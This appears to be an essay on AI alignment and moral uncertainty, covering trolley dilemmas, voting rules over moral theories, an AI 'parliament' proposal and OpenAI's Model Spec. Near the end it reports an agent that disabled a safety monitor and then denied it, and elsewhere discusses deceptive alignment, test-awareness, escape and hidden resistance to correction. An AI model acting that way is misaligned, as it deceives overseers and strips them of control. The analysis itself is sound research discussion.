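People who accept that a powerful machine with unintended goals could be lethal still disagree about how likely anyone is to build one. Yudkowsky is pessimistic largely because he thinks engineers must succeed on their first critical try. He argues that they can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but that a mistake with a sufficiently powerful one would kill everyone. He also expects some problems, such as a machine deliberately appearing more aligned than it is, to emerge only once systems are capable enough to be dangerous.

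Russell is more hopeful. He thinks companies have a strong commercial reason to build machines that defer to people, since one domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner could ruin the whole industry. Carlsmith takes the worry about alien motivations seriously but finds it less troubling than Yudkowsky does, especially for systems of intermediate ability.

The argument holds even if one is quite optimistic on this point. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a hundred thousand would save 80,000 lives in expectation, far more than a better rule for unavoidable car crashes is likely to save. But nobody can measure whether a given piece of research lowers the chance by that much, or at all. Someone who distrusts such estimates may reasonably prefer work with smaller but visible benefits.

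### Whose preferences

The claim that engineers can manage without resolving moral dilemmas is harder to defend. Russell chooses the word "preferences" because it seems free of moral judgements. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) objects that a preference is only what seems valuable to a particular person. When its author pressed people in AI on what they meant by value alignment, they typically answered "the user's values", which are not humanity's values and may not be good ones. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a response to Russell's book, asks whose preferences count as "ours" and notes that moral and political philosophers have long argued about this.

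Russell's own proposals answer several such questions. As a first approach, he would treat everyone's preferences equally, which he compares to early utilitarianism. He would count animals only as far as humans care about them, because Antarctic krill outnumber us fifty thousand to one and giving each animal equal weight would be catastrophic for us. He thinks machines may need to make an exception for people who actively want others to suffer. He also told Gardels that when Americans and Chinese people want conflicting things, somebody has to make a tradeoff, whether that is an AI system, the UN or God. These positions may be sensible, but they are moral positions that other people reject.

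Dale and Saad go further and say that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause catastrophe as easily as prevent it. Russell's partial reply is that a machine watching an official take bribes to pay for his children's schooling should learn that he wants them to be educated, and help him achieve that honestly. This works only when the desire behind the bad act is decent.

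The best defence is to set a more modest goal, since engineers do not need a complete theory of whose preferences count to build a machine that leaves humanity alive and lets people correct it. Similarly, one reply to the LessWrong post *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?* argues that a safe AI will need some information about human values but does not need all of them built in. The AI could instead do what a well-motivated person would do when acting on someone else's behalf. "Well-motivated" is still a moral term, but people agree about its clear cases far more than they agree about Footbridge.

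Carlsmith writes that when people worried about extinction are asked "aligned with whom?", they often feel that they have just explained that everyone is about to die and the questioner wants to argue about "monkey politics". He has some sympathy with them and agrees that such disputes should sometimes be put aside. His example is Queen Cersei in *Game of Thrones*, who fails to do this when she holds back her forces to secure her own throne while an army of the dead marches on the realm.

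But Carlsmith thinks the question exposes a difficulty in Yudkowsky's own view. Yudkowsky has argued that losing a single part of human value could make the future worthless, for example if people spent their lives in machines that simulate experiences. Some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome that future. If slight differences in values are so destructive under extreme optimisation, these friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as a misaligned AI would be. One could reply that people would come to agree if they reflected enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

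This creates a difficulty for the argument against trolley cases, whether or not small differences in values are disastrous when a machine optimises hard. If they are, disagreements between humans matter a great deal, and wrong answers to disputed moral questions may not be survivable. If they are not, a machine with roughly human values might turn out well enough, and the technical problem would be easier than Yudkowsky thinks. Carlsmith suspects that many humans would do much better with such power than a machine with random goals, and says this might offer clues about AI. Yudkowsky can avoid part of the difficulty by keeping to his low bar, because people could survive in a future far from what he would call valuable.

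### Knowing values and acting on them

Language models can explain what is wrong with pushing the man off the footbridge, but this doesn't show that the technical problem is nearly solved, because a model can know what people value without acting on it. Here, a model knows people's values if it can predict what they would approve of, and it acts on those values if they guide its choices even when nobody is checking. Russell remarks that criminologists do not become criminals by studying crime. Similarly, a swindler may understand honesty very well without being honest.

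Language models have contained knowledge of human values for years. The LessWrong reply notes that even GPT-3, from 2020, contained a great deal of it, and that keeping it out would have been difficult. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect motivation to be harder. Reality "hits back" at the wrong predictions a system makes when it has a false belief, but does not correct its goals in this way. A model that wants to be helpful and one that only wants high scores may give the same answers throughout training, in which case training would not favour the helpful one.

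Optimists reply that developers can do the correcting, since they choose what to reward and can penalise a lie as readily as a factual error. If a model learns an overly simple rule, such as never to lie, further examples can teach it the exceptions. This is a fair answer for situations that developers can create and judge, but it is less convincing for those they cannot rehearse safely, such as a real opportunity for a model to escape its operators' control, and for models that recognise when they are being tested.

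A model's fluency about trolley cases is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026 after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities seemed to be outpacing safety and alignment. Axios took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. Neither concern involves a moral dilemma, since nearly everyone agrees that a model should not attack other people's computers or work against the goals its developers intended. A model this advanced could presumably explain why.

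The episode fits the view that the technical problem is separate from disputes about trolleys. Because OpenAI found the risks before it released the model, the episode does not show that a failure would be lethal. Clean test results would not have settled much either. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the next month, OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

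### Where the effort should go

Someone might accept all three premises and still resist the conclusion, because it also depends on how much extra work on each problem would achieve. A philosopher who stops writing about Footbridge may have little to contribute to training methods. If Dale and Saad are right that the normative problem is neglected, an additional person might accomplish more on it, even if the technical problem is more urgent overall.

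The argument gives engineers a good reason to try to make machines honest and correctable before anyone reaches a verdict on Switch. It gives much less reason to postpone the question of whose preferences a machine should serve, because a company that learned to make a powerful machine do exactly what its owners intended would need an answer as soon as it turned the machine on.

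## How a machine could act while unsure which moral theory is right

People who disagree about Footbridge may still agree on how a machine should act despite their disagreement. Philosophers distinguish moral uncertainty, which is being unsure which moral theory is true, from being unsure of the facts. Some have proposed rules for acting under moral uncertainty, and AI researchers have adapted these rules to machines. A machine that followed them would resemble Russell's machine, which is unsure what people prefer. Russell's machine can learn more by watching people, but watching people would not settle whether utilitarianism is true.

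### Adding up the theories

The most direct rule copies the usual treatment of uncertainty about facts. The builders assign each theory a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so that the credences add up to 1. Each theory *i* also gives every act *a* a score *Wᵢ*(*a*). The expected choiceworthiness of an act is the sum of its scores, each weighted by the credence *Cᵢ* in the theory:

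EC(*a*) = *C*₁*W*₁(*a*) + … + *CₙWₙ*(*a*)

Suppose a robot is standing on the footbridge, and its builders have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that counts deaths. Pushing the man scores −1 on this theory and refraining scores −5. They have a credence of 0.4 in a theory that forbids pushing, on which pushing scores −*x* and refraining scores 0. Then

EC(push) = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−*x*) = −0.6 − 0.4*x*

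EC(refrain) = 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3

The robot should push only if *x* is below 6. Pushing scores higher than not pushing if *x* is 4 (−2.2), but lower if *x* is 10 (−4.6).

Neither theory fixes *x*. The second theory ranks refraining above pushing, and any positive *x* fits that ranking. To choose a number, the builders have to compare a broken prohibition with a count of deaths, and the two theories share no unit. Some deontologists would say that no number of lives saved could justify pushing. If the builders represent this by making *x* infinite, the robot must refrain even when their credence in the second theory is one in a million.

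In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) demonstrated the problem using a simulated version of Switch. When they multiplied the deontological scores by ten, the theory still ranked the acts in the same order, but the agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness behaved quite differently.

The builders could avoid the comparison by having the robot follow the most likely theory. The robot would then push for any *x*. But it would also push if the credences were 0.51 and 0.49, however wrong pushing would be under the less likely theory. The result also depends on how the builders count theories. If they divide the death-counting theory into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, the most likely theory becomes the one that forbids pushing, even though the combined credence in the death-counting versions is still 0.6.

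Another option is to equalize the variance of the theories' scores. For each theory, the builders subtract the average score across the available acts from each act's score, then divide by the standard deviation. When there are only two acts, every theory then gives +1 to the one it favours and −1 to the other. Pushing therefore gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and refraining gets −0.2, so the robot pushes whatever *x* is. Splitting a theory in two makes no difference here, since both versions still favour pushing. But the rule ignores how much is at stake, at least in a single choice between two acts.

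### Trolley cases on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman tested two voting rules with agents that learn from numerical rewards. An agent moves around a small grid while a trolley rolls towards *X* people, where *X* is between 1 and 10. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley takes the side track. The utilitarian scores count everyone harmed, and the deontological scores count only harm that the agent causes.

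The grid has four versions, one of which is Switch. Another puts two people on the side track and adds a large man whom the agent can push. In the guard version, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can reach the man. In the doomsday version, the agent can trigger an event that harms a huge number of people.

Ecoffet and Lehman describe a rule they call Nash voting, in which a separate neural network votes on behalf of each moral theory. Every network gets the same budget and uses it to vote for or against the available acts. The program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, then carries out the act with the highest total. The networks train against each other, ideally until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own votes.

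In Switch, each network had only one decision to influence, so it used all its votes on that decision. The theory with the higher credence always won, whether there were two people on the main track or ten. The networks became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes when each episode contained two trolley problems and the number of people in the second was unknown, because votes saved in the first could be used in the second.

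Variance voting rules out tactical voting. The program estimates how good each act is according to each theory, rescales the estimates to equalize variance, weights them by credence and adds them up. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory's vote is stronger when its estimates for the available acts differ more than usual. As a simplified example, suppose the agent makes one choice per episode, with *X* spread evenly between 1 and 10. The square root of the average variance is then about 2.6 for the utilitarian scores and 0.5 for the deontological ones. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the vote for diverting the trolley is 0.6 × (*X* − 1)/2.6 and the vote against is 0.4 × 1/0.5 = 0.8. The agent diverts the trolley when five people are on the main track (0.92) but not when there are four (0.69).

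The version with the large man tests whether a rule can find a compromise. Its scores are as follows:

| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Stay on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is not the best option under either theory, but when *X* is 5 it is a close second under both. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly similar. Nash voting almost never did, because a network with even slightly more credence than the other could force the choice of its own top option.

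Under variance voting, adding the doomsday option made the agent stay on course in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley, even though both theories rank doomsday last and the agent never chose it. Nash voting did not have this problem. Variance voting is affected because doomsday scores −300 for utilitarianism but only −10 for deontology. This widens the range of utilitarian scores far more, so the gap between one death and five becomes very small by comparison. In the simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to save the five people rises from about 0.57 to about 0.89.

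The guard version revealed a problem that cannot arise with a single choice. An agent trained with a standard learning method often lied to the guard and then failed to push the man, which is pointless to a utilitarian and wrong to a deontologist. This happened because the utilitarian estimate was calculated as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, but deontology outvoted it there. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by basing each theory's estimate on what the agent would actually do next.

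Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that any rule will have all the properties one would want. A theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that a rule without randomness cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one predetermined theory always decides. Variance voting respects unanimity but is affected by irrelevant options such as doomsday. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting has the opposite weakness, though they offer no proof.

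These experiments are small, with one training run for each variant and scores that the researchers wrote by hand. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, they picked the result that looked most representative to them. The main flaws in the two rules are still believable because they follow from the rules themselves. It is less clear how either rule would work if the machine had to recognise harm for itself.

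Someone also has to supply the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders, but a survey would measure how many people believe a theory, not how likely it is to be true. Even if people no longer have to agree about the footbridge, they still have to agree on credences and a voting rule, and anyone who can work out the result in advance may argue for the rule that favours their side.

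### Leaving some comparisons open

Expected choiceworthiness and variance voting both give the machine a complete ranking of its options. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against giving such a ranking to machines that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as systems that ration medical care or control weapons. His argument starts from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking can satisfy certain attractive principles all at once.

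In rough outline, one such proof, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a million people whose welfare is very high, at 100.

1. Raise their welfare to 101 and add an enormous number of people with lives just worth living, at welfare 1. Everyone already there gains and the new lives are good ones, so the outcome is no worse.
2. Give everyone welfare 2 instead. If enough people were at the bottom, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
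3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better, since each person is better off and all are still equal.
4. Compare the result with the original million. A population with excellent lives seems at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

Each step seems reasonable, but together they imply that the original population is better than itself. A machine with a complete ranking must therefore violate at least one of the four principles. Eckersley thinks learning the ranking from human feedback would not help, because people who judge the pairs one at a time will produce the same circular ranking.

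He proposes leaving some pairs unranked. Giving up a single comparison, such as the last one, is not enough. The first three steps together imply that the enormous population is better than the original million, so a machine that keeps those steps still ranks that pair, and its ranking contradicts the fourth principle. The same reasoning applies to any other link in the circle, so the machine has to leave at least two of the principles uncertain.

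Eckersley proves a similar result for machines that assign probabilities to comparisons. The principles in a circle of *n* steps cannot all hold, so their probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1. At least one principle must therefore have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated, which is 25% or more when there are four steps.

When the ranking doesn't determine which option is better, Eckersley suggests that the machine could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, search for a clearly better one or, if it is very capable, do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. In the footbridge case, for example, doing nothing means letting the five die, which is what one side of the dispute recommends, and there may be no time to ask a human.

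Random choice also risks acting on a very unlikely theory. Suppose a machine picks a theory at random for each decision, in proportion to its credences, and has a credence of one in a thousand in a theory hostile to all technology. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that such a machine will eventually do something like shut down the internet. It would more likely than not act on that theory within 700 decisions. Eckersley avoids this by choosing at random only among acts that are sufficiently likely to be best. If a supervisor is available, he suggests that the machine take the act most likely to be best only if its probability exceeds the next act's by some margin, and otherwise ask. If the robot on the footbridge gave its two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the required margin were 0.3, it would ask.

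One could object that a machine with an incomplete ranking still makes a choice every time it acts, and that its choices will violate some principle just as choices based on a complete ranking would. Eckersley concedes that violations are unavoidable but answers that they will at least not systematically favour some objectives over others. This is an advantage for a hospital system that makes thousands of decisions, but it helps little in the trolley case, where the machine decides only once.

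He also thinks uncertainty might make powerful machines safer. A machine that is certain of an open-ended goal has a reason to disable anyone who might interfere. He conjectures, but has not proved, that a machine with uncertain objectives would do so only if others threatened a wide range of those objectives. This exception is large, because people who can switch a machine off threaten nearly every objective it might have.

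### A parliament of machines

Dale and Saad propose handling moral uncertainty with a parliament of AIs that have different outlooks, perhaps a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Only the parliament as a whole could affect the outside world, and only when a large share of its members, possibly all of them, agreed.

They worry that arguments could change a machine's values. An evolutionary debunking argument, for example, concludes that a moral belief is unjustified because natural selection produced it for reasons unrelated to its truth. A capable machine might accept such an argument and give up a value that people's safety depends on. Members of the parliament who think differently from one another are less likely to all fall for the same argument, so the parliament should usually fail to act rather than act disastrously. Its overseers could then update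 the members.

Dale and Saad suggest testing a parliament of three copies of GPT-4, each trained to have a different outlook. Researchers would show the copies fabricated evidence that the origin of the belief that premature death is bad gives reason to doubt it. They would then ask the copies to vote on killing a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without telling them that the person was hypothetical. If all three voted in favour, this version of the parliament would be unsafe.

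A parliament that requires unanimity has an incomplete ranking of the kind Eckersley wants, because it ranks one act above another only when every member does. It also does not need a common scale or precise credences. But it strongly favors inaction. On the footbridge, the deontologist's vote alone would stop the push, which many people would welcome. In Switch, one member who objected to pulling the lever could leave the five to die, even though most people would pull it. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach loses much of its appeal where temporary inaction is as dangerous as action. Their example is highway driving, but the same applies to a runaway train.

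The members might also collude or talk each other into the same mistake. Dale and Saad suggest making them reason and vote separately, but three copies of one model may share faults that remain even when their outlooks differ.

### What companies ask of their models

In its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI deals with moral disagreement mainly by deciding whose instructions count, without assigning credences to moral theories. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which a few hard rules override developers' and users' instructions, while other rules are defaults that people can change. OpenAI accepts that models often face questions that have no moral answer everyone can agree on, and that greater intelligence does not settle which tradeoffs to make. It does not want models to decide which instructions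 to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The October 2026 version of the Model Spec gives judgment a larger role. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that limits this judgment by warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgment for the person's. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

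The model's default on contested questions is objectivity. A user can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. It should therefore give a fair account of both sides of Footbridge, or the utilitarian case if the user asks for that. This approach works well for advice but is less helpful when the model controls the lever and has no relevant instruction. The March document describes guidance on side effects that favours reversible and proportionate actions, but somebody dies whichever way the trolley goes.

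Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. He describes the Spec as a set of deontological principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the contrast. Anthropic's approach is closer to the virtue ethics that Wallach and Allen recommended in 2008. A model with good character might handle a case that no rule covers, but people would find it harder to predict what it will do or to show that it did wrong. The two approaches differ only in degree, because OpenAI also expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on skills and dispositions that rules cannot fully capture.

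### Whether the machine follows the method

Alignment writers can object that all these proposals assume the system will follow them. Ecoffet and Lehman ensured this mostly through programming in their experiments, because they wrote the theories as tables of scores and the program counted the votes. A language model has no such table. Its developers can train it to discuss moral uncertainty or to follow a constitution, but the trained model may only appear to do so.

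OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. It says its production models do not fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and later denied it. Better credences in moral theories would not have prevented this, because no plausible theory recommended what the agent did.

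Of the methods discussed here, the parliament protects best against such a failure, since one member with bad goals could not act alone. But it would still need members that vote honestly and overseers who can correct them. Dale and Saad warn that many values give a machine a reason to resist changes to them, and that punishing the resistance people notice may teach the machine to resist in ways people can't detect.
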